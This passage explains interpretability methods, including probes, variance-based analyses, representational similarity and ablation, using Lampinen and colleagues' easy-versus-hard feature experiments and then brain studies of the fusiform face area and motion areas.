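Researchers can design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

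### Information the network has not learned to use

Decoding accuracy well above baseline does not settle whether the information is relevant to the system's task, the question in the subtitle of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). An untrained network is a clear example of high accuracy without task relevance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports that a linear decoder could recover one simple input feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. The network's random weights had carried the feature forward, but the network had not yet been trained to output it.

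It is harder to show that a trained network ignores a feature. Baker and colleagues mention the proposal that an image network trained only to name objects makes the objects' orientation linearly readable in its intermediate layers, but not in its input or output layers. An object's name doesn't depend on its orientation, but the network might need to take account of orientation to recognise the object. Because a network can use a feature that doesn't affect the correct answer, researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out whether the network uses it.

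### A feature the network uses but analyses overlook

Lampinen and colleagues also demonstrated the opposite problem. They trained small networks on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features through separate outputs:

easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, so changing any one of them changes the feature's value. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one more slowly, but by the end of training their outputs for both were perfectly accurate on new inputs.

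In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each feature affected the last hidden layer by predicting every unit's activation from the feature and calculating the share of the layer's total variance that this prediction explained. The easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance, and the hard one only about 5 percent. The network's output depended on both features equally, and the network read both from this layer with a linear classifier.

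The consequences are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the layer's total variance is 100, of which the easy feature accounts for 50, the hard feature for 5 and unrelated variation for 45. The table shows the average squared distance between the patterns for two inputs:

| The two inputs differ in | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90 |
| The hard feature only | 110 |
| The easy feature only | 290 |
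| Both features | 310 |

An analysis based on these distances would easily detect the easy feature, but the hard feature would look minor. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by which inputs produce similar patterns in each, has this problem. In the 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues, networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not look especially similar to each other.

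Other common analyses overlook the hard feature in their own ways:

| Analysis | What it shows about the hard feature |
|---|---|
| First two principal components, the directions of greatest variance | Clusters for the easy feature only |
| Labelling each unit by the feature that explains most of its activity | Most units labelled "easy", including ones that also carry the hard feature |
| Regression scored by total variance explained | A gain of only about 5 percentage points from including it |
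| Linear probe trained on the hard feature | Successful prediction |

When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. It took at least four components to raise accuracy on the hard feature above chance. They warn that sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because their training rewards reconstructing the parts of the activations with the most variance.

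A probe avoids the problem only if the researcher already suspects what the hard feature is. A researcher who knows that the network tracks whether four particular inputs have an odd sum can train a probe for it, but one exploring an unfamiliar network would have little reason to try that combination among thousands of others. Univariate tests have the same limitation. With enough inputs, a contrast between the hard feature's two values would detect the units that carry it, but the researcher would have to choose that contrast first.

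To check whether the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average change in the layer when a feature switched from absent to present, then added or subtracted that change. For the easy feature, this reversed the network's answer on every test item without affecting the hard feature. For the hard feature, it likewise reversed the network's answers about that feature, but extremely large changes also altered the answers about the easy one. The hard feature needed a much smaller change. If the variance differs tenfold, the average shift in the pattern differs by a factor of √10, or about three.

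Two causes explain most of the imbalance. The network learns the easy feature first, and it can represent a complicated feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the ways of representing its inputs, the gap disappeared. The general pattern had exceptions, such as an experiment in which image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour more easily. So variance does not reliably indicate how simple a feature is or how much the network relies on it.

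These experiments used small networks and tasks designed to separate variance from importance, and Lampinen and colleagues describe the extension to brains as speculative. The results still show that a stronger signal is not necessarily more important. Homomorphic encryption, an extreme example, allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step uses the information, but no simple decoder can read it. Such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, and the 2025 paper cites this as a hint that practical limits push learning systems towards simpler formats.

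### Silencing selective units

Researchers can silence a unit to test whether a system uses it, a method called ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image networks to test whether those that respond mainly to one class of image matter most. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

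Other experiments, which Leavitt and Morcos review in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), complicate that conclusion. Amjad and colleagues obtained the same result when they silenced units one at a time, but selectivity appeared beneficial as they silenced more units together. Ukita found that silencing units selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than silencing less selective ones. In the language model that Antverg and Belinkov studied, altering the neurons ranked highest by a contrast affected the output more than altering those ranked highest by a probe. Selectivity for a class of image may therefore be a poor guide to a unit's importance, even if selectivity for simpler features or for grammar is a better one.

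Redundancy could explain why silencing units one at a time gives different results from silencing them together. Suppose five units each have an activation of 1 for a face and 0 for anything else, and the network reports a face if their sum is above 1.5. Silencing any one, two or three of them changes nothing, but silencing four makes the network miss every face. A researcher who silenced the units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although the network's decision depends entirely on the group.

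Silencing units after training also cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) explains that the rest of the network learned its weights with the silenced unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), their follow-up work found that encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool them), while reducing it made them more robust to natural distortions of the images. The 2023 paper also reports that class selectivity is important in the early epochs, or passes through the training data. Ablation in the finished network could miss that contribution completely.

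### When ablation does too much

Silencing a unit can also disrupt a network for reasons that have little to do with the information the unit carries. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for a face and 0 for a house, unit 2 is always 5, and the network outputs "face" if their sum is above 5.5. Unit 2 carries no information about the picture, but setting it to 0 reduces the sum to at most 1, so the network never outputs "face". This could lead to the false conclusion that unit 2 carries information about faces. Replacing unit 2's activation with its average, 5, avoids this error because it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

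That remedy does not work when an uninformative unit helps to cancel noise. In the earlier example of two units with shared noise, the decoder subtracted 0.9 times unit 2 from unit 1 and was right 87 percent of the time. If a network made its decisions this way, replacing unit 2 with its average would lower accuracy to 69 percent. The network would be using unit 2, even though that unit alone does not predict the stimulus. Ablation tests whether a unit contributes to performance, but a unit can contribute without representing the variable the researcher is studying.

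Controls help to distinguish a specific contribution from general damage. Suppose a researcher silences 100 face-selective units and, in a separate test, 100 randomly chosen units from the same layer:

| Units silenced | Accuracy for faces | Accuracy for houses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 100 face-selective units | 60% | 85% |
| 100 random units | 84% | 84% |

Silencing the selected units lowers accuracy by 30 points for faces, to 60 percent, and by 5 points for houses, while silencing random units lowers it by 6 points for each. This is good evidence that the selected units contribute particularly to recognising faces. If accuracy for houses had also fallen to 60 percent, the units might instead contribute to something both tasks need, such as detecting edges. The random units should be about as active as the selected ones, because silencing very active units may disrupt the next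 layer more, whatever they respond to.

Even a well-controlled intervention tests only the units or features that the researcher chose. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose them with regression, principal components or clustering, so they can confirm that the easy feature matters without noticing the hard one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other contributions to the same behaviour, making one mechanism look like the only one.

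### Stimulating the face area

Interventions in brains are much less precise. Baker and colleagues note that stimulating or inactivating tissue often affects whole regions rather than particular cells or circuits. But these experiments can still show whether the brain uses the information in a region, which neither a contrast nor a decoder can show, and they have done so for the fusiform face area (FFA).

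Baker and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Schalk and colleagues, *Facephenes and Rainbows*, as evidence that electrical stimulation of the FFA makes people see face-like images. They also cite a 2002 study of patients by Barton and colleagues as evidence that damage to the FFA impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Stimulation shows that activity beginning in this area can lead to the perception of a face, and damage shows that normal face recognition depends on the area or on tissue close to it.

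This strengthens Kanwisher and colleagues' argument, based on their contrast, that the face-preferring patch has a specialised role. It also weakens Haxby and colleagues' reply about prosopagnosia, which was that nobody had shown the critical damage was to this patch. Their decoder could identify faces without the patch's most responsive voxels, which showed that the remaining tissue contained information about faces, but not that a person could recognise faces using only that tissue.

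Neither stimulation nor injury shows that face perception happens only in the FFA, because stimulation may spread to connected areas and an injury can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged region. A face-like percept during stimulation also does not show what the area ordinarily does with its weaker responses to shoes or chairs.

Motion perception is a similar case. In people, fMRI decoding of motion was less accurate in V5/MT+ than in V1. But Nichols and Newsome changed monkeys' judgements of the direction of motion by stimulating MT, the monkey counterpart of V5/MT+, so activity there affects decisions about motion, at least in monkeys. V1 may well contribute too, but its higher decoding accuracy does not establish that it contributes more.

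Researchers can know that a system uses some activity without knowing what that activity represents. A frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap that catches prey. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have known this for decades and still debate whether the activity means "food" or "small moving object". Changing the stimulus can narrow the possibilities. If frogs snap just as readily at cardboard shapes that move like worms, the frogs probably do not rely on features that only real worms have.

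Finding out whether the brain uses the face information that Cox and Rogers decoded from the frontal and parietal lobes would require both kinds of test. Researchers could disrupt those regions and measure whether people become worse at recognising faces but not places or objects. They would also need to include strangers' faces, so that a loss of knowledge about celebrities could not explain the result.
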